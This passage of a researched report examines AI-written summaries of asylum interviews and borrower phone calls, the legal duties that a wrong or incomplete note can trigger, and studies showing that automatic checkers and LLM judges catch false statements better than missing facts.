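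Tuckett finished his report before ACS launched, and only six of the caseworkers he surveyed had used it, so the report isn't a verdict on that tool. His finding that effectiveness and reliability were "varied" was about a separate tool for searching information about applicants' countries. Open Rights Group wants the inspectorate to investigate both tools, and said in October that neither had been independently inspected. The Home Office plans no independent audit because, it says, the tools are still at an early stage, but every asylum caseworker now has access to them.

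It isn't clear that the rollout has made the system faster. Open Rights Group calculated that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. The tool may not have caused either change, but the figures make it hard to argue that its speed is worth the risk of errors.

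### The applicant can't correct the summary

Applicants can get the transcript and recording of their interview and ask for corrections to the transcript. They can't see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't tell them it exists. In an earlier answer, published by Parallel Parliament, a minister said that the Home Office doesn't give applicants details of its processes or tools and that the introduction of AI hadn't changed this.

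Caseworkers write their private notes after reading the evidence, whereas ACS gives them an account of it that they can read first. This weakens one possible defence of the policy, that applicants don't normally check a caseworker's notes either. The man in the invented example would spot the missing visit at once, because he knows what happened. Even if he corrected a mistake in the transcript, the summary would stay wrong unless somebody ran the tool again.

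The March 2026 legal opinion for Open Rights Group concluded that fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants that it is using AI, explain how, and give them the summary. It described the Home Office's failure to tell applicants as "likely to be unlawful". Its other criticisms depend more on how caseworkers use the tool. A caseworker who relies on a summary instead of the transcript may overlook relevant evidence or base the decision on a material error of fact, and a court can overturn a decision for either reason. The Home Office must also make adequate enquiries into the tool's accuracy, and an inaccurate summary of someone's personal data can breach data protection law.

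Alsherif and Deen report that the opinion found the tools themselves "likely unlawful", a stronger conclusion than most of its others. The opinion is advice to an organisation that campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, not a court ruling. Still, the argument about fairness doesn't depend on the tools' error rate, because an applicant could reasonably want to check the summary even if 99% of summaries were perfect.

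Applicants can usually appeal a Home Office refusal to a tribunal. Unlike judges in an American appeal court, the tribunal's judges can hear the applicant's evidence themselves, so the man could explain that the soldiers came twice. But he may wait a long time for the hearing. According to Tuckett, new asylum appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to well over 29,000 in 2023–24, and the backlog has grown.

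Campaigners and officials have not publicly identified any refusal that an ACS error caused, but this is weak evidence that there have been none, because the refusal letter would say only that the man's account was inconsistent. If he won his appeal, the mistake would look like the caseworker's.

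## What happens to a borrower when the loan file misstates a conversation?

Borrowers who phone their lender face a similar risk to asylum applicants, but there is far less public evidence of it. Lenders don't publish checks like the Home Office's, and regulators, courts and ombudsmen have not publicly traced a borrower's loss to an AI-written call note. The documented cases involve notes that people typed, requests that nobody answered and calls that nobody can find. But many things a borrower says create duties for the lender under lending rules, so it is possible to work out what a wrong note would do.

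### What an applicant says about money

In the United States, a spoken request for credit counts as an application if the lender takes applications that way. Regulation B, which implements the federal ban on credit discrimination, generally gives the lender 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Suppose a woman says she earns $4,200 a month, but the summary records $2,400, and the lender refuses the loan because that income is too low. The notice can give low income as the reason without mentioning the $2,400, so she has to guess that the lender has the wrong figure.

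Mortgage lenders must check income against documents such as payslips, which should expose a misstated income. Spoken expenses are harder to check. A credit report lists card debts but not the $600 a month that an applicant gives her mother. If the summary leaves that out, the lender may approve a loan she can't afford. The lender may also turn her down wrongly if she says she has stopped paying her mother and the summary says she still does.

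The purpose of a loan can decide which laws protect the borrower. *Mortgage Servicing* (July 2026), a manual for examiners at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, explains that the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act covers debts taken on mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If a man borrows to replace the family van and mentions that he sometimes delivers parcels in it, a summary that gives the purpose as "delivery van" may later lead a collector to assume that the Act doesn't apply. A court would look at the real purpose, but the summary would be the first evidence in the file.

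The same two words could shorten the time a lender must keep the evidence that would correct them. Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer applications, and the written or recorded information used to assess them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant, but the period for business credit is usually 12 months. If the underwriter read only the summary, the lender could also argue that it needn't keep the recording because nobody used it.

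### Job loss, illness and death

Regulation X sets most of the duties of American mortgage servicers. Under its official commentary, a borrower who phones to ask what help exists has only made an inquiry. If she says she wants to apply and gives information the servicer would use to assess her, such as her new income, she has applied for *loss mitigation*, the industry's term for alternatives to foreclosure such as reduced payments. Unless a foreclosure sale is less than 45 days away, the servicer then has five business days to write to her and list anything missing from her application. Once the application is complete, the servicer generally has 30 days to assess her for every available option, and it usually can't begin foreclosure in the meantime.

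If the note reads "Borrower lost job, asked about options", the file records the borrower's application as an inquiry. The servicer then sends no letter, so she doesn't learn which documents to send, and she may believe the servicer is considering her case. A note that reverses what a borrower said can end help that has already begun, for example if "not well enough to work" is recorded as "well enough to work".

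Regulation X provides some protection against a lost call. If a borrower stays behind on payments, the servicer must try to speak to her by the 36th day and write to her by the 45th. By the 45th day, it must also assign staff she can reach by phone, according to LegalFix's copy of the rule, *Continuity of contact*. But *Mortgage Servicing*, in the federal government's online rulebook (the eCFR), exempts small servicers from nearly all these duties.

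One remark from a borrower can change how a lender handles a loan. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service settles complaints about financial firms as a free alternative to the courts. In its case *DRN-5775858*, Mrs G told Barclays that her income had fallen. The bank went through her budget, found she couldn't pay anything towards the loan, froze the interest and agreed not to pursue the debt for two months. When she said nothing had improved, it added a third month. If a note had left out the fall in income, the next agent would have seen only missed payments.

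The CFPB's *General servicing policies, procedures, and requirements*, the official text and commentary for one part of Regulation X, says a caller might mention that the borrower has died or divorced. The servicer must be able to keep that information and promptly contact anyone who may now own the home. Suppose a caller says, "The house was my husband's. He died in March." If the agent writes only "Caller asked about husband's account", the next agent may refuse to discuss the loan with her because she isn't the borrower.

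### Disputes, phone calls and bankruptcy

Once a loan is in collection, a few words can limit what a collector may do. These examples are invented.

| The borrower says | If the note leaves it out | If the note reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't owe that fee" | The lender may report the debt without saying that she disputes part of it | "Accepts fee": her later written dispute looks like a change of story |
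| "Stop phoning me" | The calls continue | "Prefers phone": the calls may increase |
| "I'll pay on Friday" | Nobody expects the payment, so staff keep chasing her | "Won't pay on Friday": she appears to refuse |
| "I filed for bankruptcy on Monday" | Staff keep collecting when the law has told them to stop | "Hasn't filed": staff who check the note find a reason to continue |

American law often gives a spoken dispute less force than a written one. If a borrower disputes a debt in writing within 30 days of receiving a debt collector's notice, the collector must stop collecting until it sends verification. A phone call doesn't have that effect. But a collector that knows or should know that a debt is disputed must say so when it reports the debt to a credit agency, even if the dispute was only spoken. If software leaves the dispute out of the notes on a call, the collector could therefore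 break the law without any employee intending to.

Mortgage servicers have similar duties. They must usually acknowledge a borrower's written notice of error within five business days and answer it within 30. For 60 days, they can't report the disputed payment to credit agencies as overdue. A spoken complaint doesn't trigger these duties, but the CFPB expects servicers to tell dissatisfied callers how to complain in writing. Staff relying on the file have no reason to do so if it records the complaint only as "Customer asked about late fee."

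Under Regulation V, lenders that supply data to credit agencies must have reasonable written policies for keeping it accurate. They generally have 30 days to investigate a dispute that a borrower sends them directly. But an investigation won't help much if the lender only compares the credit report with the faulty note that caused the error.

Regulation F governs debt collectors, but usually not lenders that collect their own loans. A collector must stop phoning a borrower who tells it to, although it can still write to her. To stop nearly all contact, she has to put the request in writing. A collector also may not call at a time it knows or should know is inconvenient, so the overnight shift in Rocket's example could become a material fact. Collectors that record calls must keep each recording for three years.

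The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6069939* describes a case in Britain in which a borrower asked a bank to contact them only in writing. The ombudsman's investigator thought the bank should have agreed, and recommended that it pay £150 for poor service. The borrower didn't accept the recommendation and asked for an ombudsman's decision.

Bankruptcy has the strongest effect because an American filing normally halts collection at once. CFPB examiners check whether servicers properly identify accounts in bankruptcy. If a summary changes "I might file" to "I've filed", the lender may stop collecting unnecessarily. This is one of the easier errors to correct, because the lender can search federal court records for a filing.

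Lenders act on a promise to pay, even though it has no special legal status of this kind. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5484994*, a Santander agent told a borrower to call back after his third payment and warned that the account was close to default if the arrangement broke. On such an account, a wrong amount or date in the note of the call could make a borrower who had kept his promise appear to have broken it.

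### One call, three faulty notes

Ms Ortiz is a hypothetical American borrower with a small loan secured on her home and a $250 payment due on the first of each month. On 1 June she phones the servicer and explains that she lost her job on Friday and will receive about $1,600 a month in unemployment benefit. She says she can pay $150 instead of $250 and asks the servicer to consider her for a repayment plan. She also disputes a $25 late fee from April because she paid on time. The agent promises to send her the forms.

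The first faulty note is short:

> Customer will pay $150. Asked about April late fee.

The record leaves out the borrower's lost job, the benefit and her request for a plan, which together made her call an application. Nothing in the record is plainly false, but because of these omissions she gets no letter within five business days. The record also omits the agent's promise to send forms, so nobody else knows to send them. It lists her dispute about the fee as a question, and nobody tells her how to make a formal complaint.

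The borrower keeps paying $150 a month. Suppose the servicer holds part-payments until they add up to a full instalment, then credits the oldest one due. By 1 July she has paid $300, which settles June's $250 instalment a month late and leaves $50. July's instalment remains unpaid throughout August. The servicer doesn't have to try to speak to her until early August, when July's instalment is 36 days overdue, so under the rule that should bring a lost call to light, it takes two months to discover it.

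If that contact also fails and nothing else changes, by the following 1 April she will have made every payment she offered, $1,650 in total. That covers six instalments, up to November's. December's will then be 121 days overdue, and American servicers can generally begin foreclosure once a borrower is more than 120 days behind.

The second note keeps nearly everything but changes the amount:

> The borrower lost her job and receives a benefit of $1,600 a month. She wants a repayment plan, and the agent will send the forms. She disputes the April late fee and says she paid on time. She will pay $250.

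She gets her forms, and the servicer can look into the fee. But when she pays $150, she appears to have broken a promise on the first day. Whoever assesses her application may also conclude that she can manage the normal instalment and doesn't need a plan. If the agent uses the note to set up a bank payment, $250 will leave her account, and her bank may charge her for an overdraft.

The third note gets the amount right but reverses the dispute:

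> Lost job. Benefit $1,600 a month. Wants repayment plan, agent to send forms. Can pay $150. Accepts April late fee.

This error probably does the least damage. The account ledger should show when she paid in April, so the servicer could easily correct the fee if she complained in writing. Even if she never pays the fee, US rules forbid charging a new one on an otherwise full, on-time payment just because the old one is outstanding. But staff may think she has changed her story, and might then be less inclined to believe her about things the ledger doesn't record, such as what the agent promised.

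A check for false statements would catch the second and third notes but could easily miss the first, which puts her home at risk.

### Must a servicer keep a note that software wrote?

An American mortgage servicer must be able to assemble a *servicing file* on each loan within five days. According to the CFPB, the file includes a record of every transaction, the document that secures the loan, certain papers from the borrower and "notes created by servicer personnel reflecting communications with the borrower". That wording dates from 2013, when staff normally wrote the notes.

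If an agent reads a machine's draft, corrects it and saves it, the result is probably still a note that personnel created. The agent used software as a tool, even though the software did most of the writing. That is harder to argue for a summary that goes into the account without anyone reading it, because "servicer personnel," read literally, doesn't include software.

But the file must also include, where applicable, a report of the data fields that the servicer's electronic systems created. The official examples include fields that record collection calls and loss mitigation assessments. A summary stored in its own field fits that description fairly well. Servicers must also keep records of their actions on an account until a year after the borrower pays off the loan or it moves to another servicer, so a servicer would struggle to argue that it could throw the summary away.

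It is less clear whether a servicer must keep the recording. The list doesn't mention audio, but a recording of an agent waiving a fee arguably documents an action on the account. A servicer that rejects this argument might delete the recording after six months and keep a wrong summary of the call for 30 years.

Borrowers have an advantage over asylum applicants because they can ask to see the notes. The rule gives them no independent right to the file, but a servicer must provide a copy of its contents on request, subject to Regulation X's limits on information requests. A recorded call counts as available under the commentary on those requests if staff have organized recordings or transcripts and can find the right one with reasonable effort. Automatic transcription makes calls easier to search, so it may make them harder for a servicer to withhold.

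When a loan changes servicers, the old servicer must pass on the current status of any loss mitigation discussions. The new servicer must look for missing documents and request them from the old servicer before asking the borrower. In the CFPB's example, a borrower's payments match a modified loan but no modification agreement has arrived, so the new servicer can tell that something is missing. It would have no similar clue that a late-fee waiver was left out of Ms Hall's note.

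### Would an examiner notice?

Under the CFPB's July manual, examiners listen to live and taped calls, mainly to judge how well the servicer has trained its staff. They also listen to a sample of collection calls, and interview borrowers if complaints or documents suggest a violation. None of these steps requires them to compare a call note with the recording, though an examiner who had both could.

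Examiners check credit reports by comparing the servicer's system with what the servicer reported to the credit agencies. If a faulty note led staff to enter the wrong status in the system, the two will match and the comparison will not reveal the error.

The foreclosure check is better because examiners compare the amounts in the servicer's sworn statement with its main computer system, and then with all the borrower's letters, complaints and other communications. That could expose an error in the amount owed if Ms Ortiz had written a letter. If she only phoned, and the servicer kept the summary but not the recording, the examiner would be checking the sworn statement against records that contain the same mistake.

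Examiners also check whether a servicer began foreclosure after telling the borrower it wouldn't, or when it should have known that an earlier servicer had waived the charges that led to the default. Agents often make such promises by phone, so if the call summary omits one, the borrower's own account may be her only evidence.

### Australia's 21-day deadline

Under Australia's National Credit Code, borrowers give a *hardship notice* when they tell a lender, "orally or in writing", that they can't meet their repayments. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, a financial regulator, and National Australia Bank set out this rule in their *Statement of Agreed Facts and Admissions as to liability* (2025), a court document from the regulator's case against the bank. Unless the lender asks for more information, it has 21 days to send any written decision that the Code requires, and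 each further day without that decision is a separate contravention. If a summary of the conversation omits "I can't make the payments", a lender relying on it won't know that the 21 days have begun.

Since September 2023, lenders haven't had to send this notice if they and the borrower agree to defer or reduce payments for no more than 90 days. The note of the call may then be the main written evidence of what they agreed.

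ASIC has won penalties against three large banks that failed to answer hardship notices. The sums are in Australian dollars.

| Bank | Penalty | Unanswered or late | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAB and a subsidiary | $15.5 million | 345 notices | Staff misused a "reject" button |
| ANZ | $40 million | 488 customers | Inadequate hardship processes |
| Westpac | $26 million | 277 notices | Systems didn't ensure that online notices reached the right team |

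None of the penalties involved AI summaries, and Westpac's customers had used online forms, so mishearing was not the cause. Sources give different counts of the Westpac requests because the parties disagreed about the period. ASIC's *Federal Court orders Westpac to pay $26 million penalty for hardship failures* (2026) refers to more than 200 requests from 2017 to 2023. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (2026), counts 277 from October 2015 to June 2023, including 223 in the shorter period that both sides accepted.

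NAB's failure is the closest to a bad call note. ASIC and NAB's *Supplementary Statement of Agreed Facts as to relief* (2025) explains that when staff wrongly chose "reject hardship request", the software took the account out of the hardship workflow, so nobody sent a reply. NAB found that staff had wrongly used this option 746 times in seven years, about 6% of the roughly 12,600 rejected notices it reviewed. ASIC's *NAB and AFSH penalised $15.5 million for failing customers facing financial hardship* (2025) reports that the 345 customers in the case got no reply until after ASIC sued. One had asked for help with a personal loan in April 2019 and waited more than five years.

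The bank's records of why these people needed help often give little detail. Of the first 46 reasons listed in the ASIC and NAB document, nine are "Other" and one is "Not recorded by NAB". Another entry records the customer's own explanation that reduced working hours had left them unable to cover $704 on the smaller of two home loans, for one month only. "Reduced income" would have been a faithful summary, but it would have left out how little the customer was asking for.

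ASIC's *Federal Court orders $250 million combined penalties against ANZ* (2025) describes customers who told ANZ about illness, bereavement or family violence, then received default notices or calls from outside collectors while the bank left their requests unanswered. Some Westpac customers ended up with bad entries on their credit files, and the bank sold some of their debts to companies that pursued them. The measured losses at NAB were small. The bank paid 60 customers an average of about $64 for fees and interest and $475 for other harm, and corrected three credit files.

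NAB now produces a daily list of every use of the button, and an analyst reviews each one and restores any request that staff rejected by mistake. This check works because each press leaves a record. If a summary omits a spoken request for help, there may be no record to review.

### How does an ombudsman decide what was said?

British lenders don't have to record every conversation with a customer, as the Financial Conduct Authority told a complainant in the Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner's *FCA001553* (2022). When the evidence is incomplete, the ombudsman decides what probably happened.

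A recording helped the lender in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4296596*. Mr U had arranged a three-month break from payments on a Bank of Scotland loan and remembered being told that the missed payments wouldn't build up. On the recording, he asks whether they will accumulate and whether he must pay them after the three months. The agent replies, "no no, not after the three months". That reply by itself supports Mr U's account, but about half an hour into the call the agent had warned him that his arrears would grow. The agent also told him more than once to phone when the break ended and arrange higher payments. Mr U didn't phone, and the bank eventually registered a default. The ombudsman rejected his complaint.

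The call lasted more than 40 minutes. A short summary could have left out either the warning or the reassurance and still contained only things the agent said. The bank might have won without the recording because it had also sent letters, but Mr U said he hadn't received the one that set out the plan.

In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4030837*, Miss C said she had phoned Lloyds in mid-2020 about her debts and that the agent had shouted that she was bankrupt. Lloyds could find no record of the call and doubted that it had happened. The ombudsman believed that it had, because her account was detailed and consistent, and he thought the agent had probably handled it badly. But he suspected that a poor line had caused some misunderstanding, and awarded her only £150. He refused to make Lloyds refund her interest, partly because she could have sought help elsewhere in the bank.

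A couple did worse in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6026048*. They said Lloyds had promised by phone to extend their mortgage until the husband was 80, but no recordings survived and they were inconsistent about the date. The ombudsman reasoned that a bank was unlikely to agree to such a change without a formal assessment and paperwork. Lloyds did have a record of a 2022 call between the couple and another lender in its group. The record showed only that the call took place, but the ombudsman thought it might be the call they remembered, and this counted against them.

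Letters can make up for a missing call recording. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5782929*, the ombudsman read Lloyds' notes and listened to two calls with a borrower in arrears, but the bank hadn't supplied a third. The borrower believed that his new fixed rate would deal with the arrears. The ombudsman didn't need the missing call because the written offer said that the borrower had to arrange to repay the arrears separately.

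The ombudsman did not find that a note contradicted its recording in any of these four decisions. That may be because such cases are rare, or because a bank has good reason to settle early when a recording contradicts its own note. An ombudsman can give notes considerable weight. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5609376*, the ombudsman concluded from account notes of a call and from emails that a borrower and a company called Fast Loan had already settled their dispute. In the same service's *DRN-5699705*, the ombudsman reviewed the lender's contact notes and letters and the borrower's budget before siding with the lender.

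What borrowers say about their difficulties can also count against them. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6126558*, Mr G told Lloyds in several conversations that he was still struggling. In August 2025 the bank offered him another 30 days' grace but didn't apply it, and a few days later it wrote to demand payment. The bank paid him £70 for the mistake, but the ombudsman upheld the default on his loan because he had given the bank little reason to expect an improvement. A summary that changed "no work yet, but I have an interview on Monday" to "no prospect of work" could make a default look fairer than it was.

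### Errors that cost the lender

A bad note can also give a borrower more than the lender agreed to. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4977060*, a NatWest agent offered to transfer a borrower to discuss a longer loan but said approval wasn't guaranteed. Because the call was recorded, the ombudsman could reject the idea that NatWest had promised an extension. If the only evidence had been a summary saying "Agent offered longer term", the bank's own file would have supported the borrower.

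Borrowers and lenders can also disagree about amounts. A Tesco Bank customer insisted that he hadn't asked for £15,000, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5131200*. The complaint handler listened to the call again and told him that he had given that figure when the agent asked how much he wanted to transfer. If the bank had kept only a note reading "£15,000", it couldn't have ruled out a mistake by its agent.

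Some errors favour the borrower at first. If a summary of Ms Ortiz's call says that the servicer agreed to take $150 a month for six months, when it agreed to only one month, the servicer may collect $500 less than it should over the next five months. It could ask for the money later, but she would have a written record to support her. The loan's owner may be another company that relies on the servicer for accurate information about such agreements. If a summary leaves out a borrower's bankruptcy, the error can be much more expensive, because a court can order a lender that knowingly keeps collecting to pay damages.

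Regulators' penalties can be far larger than borrowers' measured losses. NAB's penalty came to about A$45,000 for each unanswered notice, while its payments to the 60 customers it compensated averaged about A$540. Idziak, the mortgage lawyer, told Mortgage Professional America that he doesn't expect regulators to accept a company's excuse that it bought an AI product and isn't responsible for what the product did.

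## Can software find a missing or altered fact?

Eight million calls are too many for people to replay, so a lender or court that wants to check its summaries will probably use more software to do it. Current checks are fairly good at spotting false statements but poor at noticing missing facts. This is a problem for someone like Ms Ortiz, because the most dangerous of the three notes about her call ("Customer will pay $150. Asked about April late fee.") contains nothing plainly false.

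### How automatic checks work

The simplest check is a word-overlap score such as ROUGE. The score barely changes when a summary reverses a fact, because "Customer has paid February" and "Customer has not paid February" differ by only one word. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) compared automatic scores with people's ratings of machine-written summaries of chats. The best word-overlap score had a correlation of only about 0.15 with the ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

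An *entailment* test instead checks whether the source conversation entails the summary, meaning that the summary must be true whenever the source is. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses this standard, defining a faithful summary as one that the source states or implies. The test should catch "has not paid", but it can't catch an omission. If a call entails "she lost her job and will pay $150", it also entails "she will pay $150". Deleting a true statement therefore never makes a summary fail, and a blank note would pass.

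Many checkers split the summary into single facts and calculate the share that the source supports, as Zhou and colleagues did. Testing each fact separately helps a reviewer find the error. The note that says Ms Ortiz will pay $250 contains seven facts: the lost job, the benefit, the plan she wants, the forms, the disputed fee, her claim that she paid on time and the $250. Six are right, so it scores 86%. The short note contains two facts, both supported, so it scores 100% even though it puts her home at risk.

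An LLM judge can apply any of these tests, or read the source and the summary and give a verdict. Breaking the task up seems to help. When Malin and colleagues had a model rate a whole summary at once, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.16, hardly better than word overlap. When the model rated each point separately and they averaged the results, the correlation rose to 0.47, and a version that accounted for the model's confidence reached 0.58. Some of that gain may be an artefact, since the people had also rated the summaries point by point.

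Checkers built for legal uses can also miss omissions. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) tested one on 115 conversations between legal experts and a chatbot that advises on Indian consumer law. The better version found 94% of the unsupported statements, but only 54% of its flags were correct. One false alarm was over an email address the user had given earlier in the chat. The checker examines only what the chatbot wrote, so it would not flag a deadline that the chatbot left out.

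### Instructions to ignore what is missing

Some checkers are explicitly instructed to ignore omissions. Koupaee and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, had several copies of a language model debate whether a summary was faithful. They gave every copy 13 guidelines, including "The summary is factually consistent even if it omits crucial details from document." They assigned half the copies the view that the summary was faithful and half the view that it wasn't, because models can often explain an error once they are told there is one. The debates caught more errors than a single judge did, but also produced more false alarms.

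This was deliberate, since a score that mixed faithfulness with completeness would be hard to interpret. To write their guidelines, Koupaee and colleagues collected the rules that models gave for their verdicts, kept those that had led to correct verdicts and reversed those that had led to wrong ones. One rule that had led to wrong verdicts was that a summary should provide crucial information, presumably because the people who labelled the test summaries had considered only faithfulness. Tuning a checker to agree with such labels will train it to overlook omissions.

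The instruction does no harm if another check covers completeness. It becomes dangerous when a lender buys a "faithfulness" checker and treats a pass as approval of the whole note.

### 500 notes with one error each

Fox, Markham and colleagues measured this weakness in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026). They work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. Their test used notes of acted or invented medical consultations. They repaired each note until it contained every fact on a checked list drawn from the transcript, then made copies with one planted error each. This produced 500 pairs of a clean note and a flawed one. The flawed note lacked a fact in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered one in 202.

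Omissions were hard to create because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the medical notes. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. So they also included notes in which a fragment of the fact, or a full restatement of it, remained elsewhere.

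The researchers tested eight designs of LLM judge, which differed in three ways. The judge checked faithfulness alone or both faithfulness and completeness, gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of 10, and answered once or eight times, with software combining the eight answers. The main measure, *paired discrimination*, is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below the clean one, counting each tie as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

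The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The design that gave a single yes-or-no answer on faithfulness scored exactly 0.50 on omissions, no better than chance, even though the researchers had a perfect version of each note for comparison.

A court or lender has no perfect version to compare against and must decide from a single summary whether to send it for review. The software judges were nearly useless for this decision. One design flagged 42% of the notes with omissions and 32% of the clean ones. The best of the scoring designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

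These results come from one OpenAI model, and the choice of model matters. When Fox and colleagues repeated part of the test with a Google model, one design flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and only 2% of the clean ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Google model could do some reasoning before answering and the OpenAI model could not. The Google model was still far better at spotting added or altered facts (0.96) than omissions (0.68).

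### Why don't rewording and voting help?

The weakness also appears outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can compare an original document with an edited copy. Fox and colleagues report that the models scored between 86% and 99.5% at finding insertions, and 57% lower on average at finding omissions, on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

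The likely cause is that language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each piece of text to other pieces, and a gap contains no text to relate. *AbsenceBench* found that models recovered much of their accuracy when markers showed where text was missing. A checker can't add such markers to a summary without already knowing where the omissions are. A fixed form might partly solve this, because a reviewer can notice an empty box headed "Promises made by agent". But a compulsory box can also lead a model to invent an entry.

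Fox and colleagues tried several simpler remedies. The prompt for their company's own judge included the rule "Omissions are NOT errors". When they deleted this rule, the judge flagged 13% of the notes with omissions, down from 16%. Adding an instruction to report important omissions, without specifying what to look for, raised the figure to 26%, but the judge flagged 12% of clean notes under all three wordings.

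Voting fails for a different reason. Combining eight answers removes many of the errors of a judge that is usually right, but if each answer is nearly a guess, it mostly makes the guess more consistent. Going from one answer to eight raised discrimination on omissions by only about 0.04 on average.

The researchers also used software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. The rewritten prompts seemed to do better on 20 consultations, but the improvement disappeared on 47 new ones. Giving the judges more time to reason did help, raising one judge's discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. It also made the judges better at finding added and altered facts, so the gap between the two kinds of error widened.

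### List the facts, then look for each one

What worked better was to replace the question "Is anything missing?" with many smaller ones. Fox and colleagues' fullest version has four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript and lists the important facts, about 39 per consultation. It never sees the note, so a gap in the note can't cause a gap in the list.
2. Another model removes facts that are unsupported, trivial or duplicated, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
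3. A model looks for each remaining fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. The software then double-checks the facts that seem to be absent.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

For Ms Ortiz's call, the list would contain the seven facts in the longer note, with the payment corrected to $150. The short note has the correct payment, but it records the dispute about the fee as a question and omits the other five facts. With the list, the model can search the short note's two sentences for each fact, such as her job loss, instead of having to detect omissions without knowing what to look for. Zhou and colleagues measured completeness in much the same way, whereas Gan and colleagues' software for loan trials predicted which facts were missing from the hearing itself.

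In a test on 47 consultations, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 2.7 times as many flawed notes as flagging notes with a low share of the listed facts, with the same rate of false alarms. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes that share, which averaged 95.3% in clean notes and 92.9% in notes with omissions.

The method therefore depends on the grades. Two models that graded the same details without written rules agreed little more than by chance, with a kappa of 0.18, while a different pair that used written rules reached 0.66. A lender would have to write its own rules, for example that a request for help or a promise to waive a fee is always critical.

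Fox and colleagues also tested a cheaper version, in which a single model uses one long prompt to list the facts and check them all in one step. This prompt, which the prompt-rewriting software had produced earlier, worked well only when the model could reason at length. The checking software flags any note that scores less than 10 out of 10.

The table compares these two detectors with two of the ordinary judges. The first two columns of figures give paired discrimination, and the last two give the share of notes flagged.

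| Check | Omissions | Added or altered facts | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, yes or no, eight answers | 0.59 | 0.87 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Judge, score out of 10, eight answers | 0.63 | 0.94 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Four-step check | 0.80 | 0.66 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single long prompt | 0.67 | 0.98 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The four-step check is weak on false statements because an invented illness doesn't remove anything from the list of facts. Anyone who used it would also need a faithfulness check. It has the advantage of identifying the missing fact, while the single prompt gives only a score. The four-step check cost about $0.45 per note. Each run of the single prompt cost under $0.05, but its flagging rates in the table combine three runs.

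### What the detectors still miss

Even the better detector missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions. It caught 59% of the notes missing a critical fact, its best result, while the four-step check caught 40%.

Both detectors missed almost all the notes in which the main statement of a fact was gone but a restatement survived elsewhere. The four-step check flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. These omissions can still cause harm, because in 55 of the 61 pairs of this kind in the whole collection, the restatement was under a different heading. Suppose the general comments on Ms Ortiz's account mention that she lost her job, but the field for financial hardship is blank. Someone who reads the whole file will learn about the job loss, but a colleague who looks only at the hardship field will miss it, as will software that uses the field to decide who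 gets an application form.

The detectors also performed differently on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran them on 261 notes from three commercial products. The four-step check flagged 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Real notes tend to lack several facts rather than one, so both detectors had more to find. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been omissions that the researchers' screening had missed. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold, it flagged 32% of the notes with confirmed omissions and 5% of the others. A buyer would have to reset the threshold using its own summaries, since one set on test notes can't be relied on.

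Some evidence suggests that the flags are meaningful. When the four-step check flagged a real note with a confirmed omission, it identified that omission about three-quarters of the time. A doctor also reviewed ten notes on which the four-step check and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which method, and agreed with the four-step check every time. But the doctor co-wrote the paper, and ten notes is a small sample.

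### What would this mean for 1,000 summaries?

Suppose a lender has 1,000 call summaries and 100 of them omit an important fact. If the detectors perform as they did on the planted errors, the results would be roughly these:

| | Single long prompt | Four-step check |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with omissions found | 37 | 25 |
| Summaries with omissions missed | 63 | 75 |
| Good summaries wrongly flagged | 56 | 24 |
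| Share of unflagged summaries with an omission | 7% | 8% |

With the single prompt, staff would review 93 summaries and find 37 with omissions, which is a better use of their time than reading all 1,000 against the transcripts. But a summary that passes is only slightly safer than an unchecked one, because the chance that it omits something important is 7% rather than 10%. At the same rates, about 500,000 incomplete summaries from eight million calls would be marked as passed and added to customers' files.

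The result also depends on how common omissions are. If half of the 1,000 summaries had an omission, the single prompt would miss about 315 of them, and 40% of the summaries it passed would be incomplete. That rate may be closer to reality, because GPT-5 lost about one key fact per customer-service conversation in Zhou and colleagues' test, though many of those facts would not be critical.

These clinical rates may not apply to loan calls or court hearings. Doctors broadly agree on what belongs in a medical note, such as allergies and doses, which makes the facts easier to list and grade. Many loan calls are short and cover a few predictable subjects, so the method might work better there. Hearings are longer and have more speakers, and the two sides may disagree about which facts are critical. In either setting, the list comes from a transcript, so the checker can't catch speech recognition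 errors.

### A fact checker for depositions

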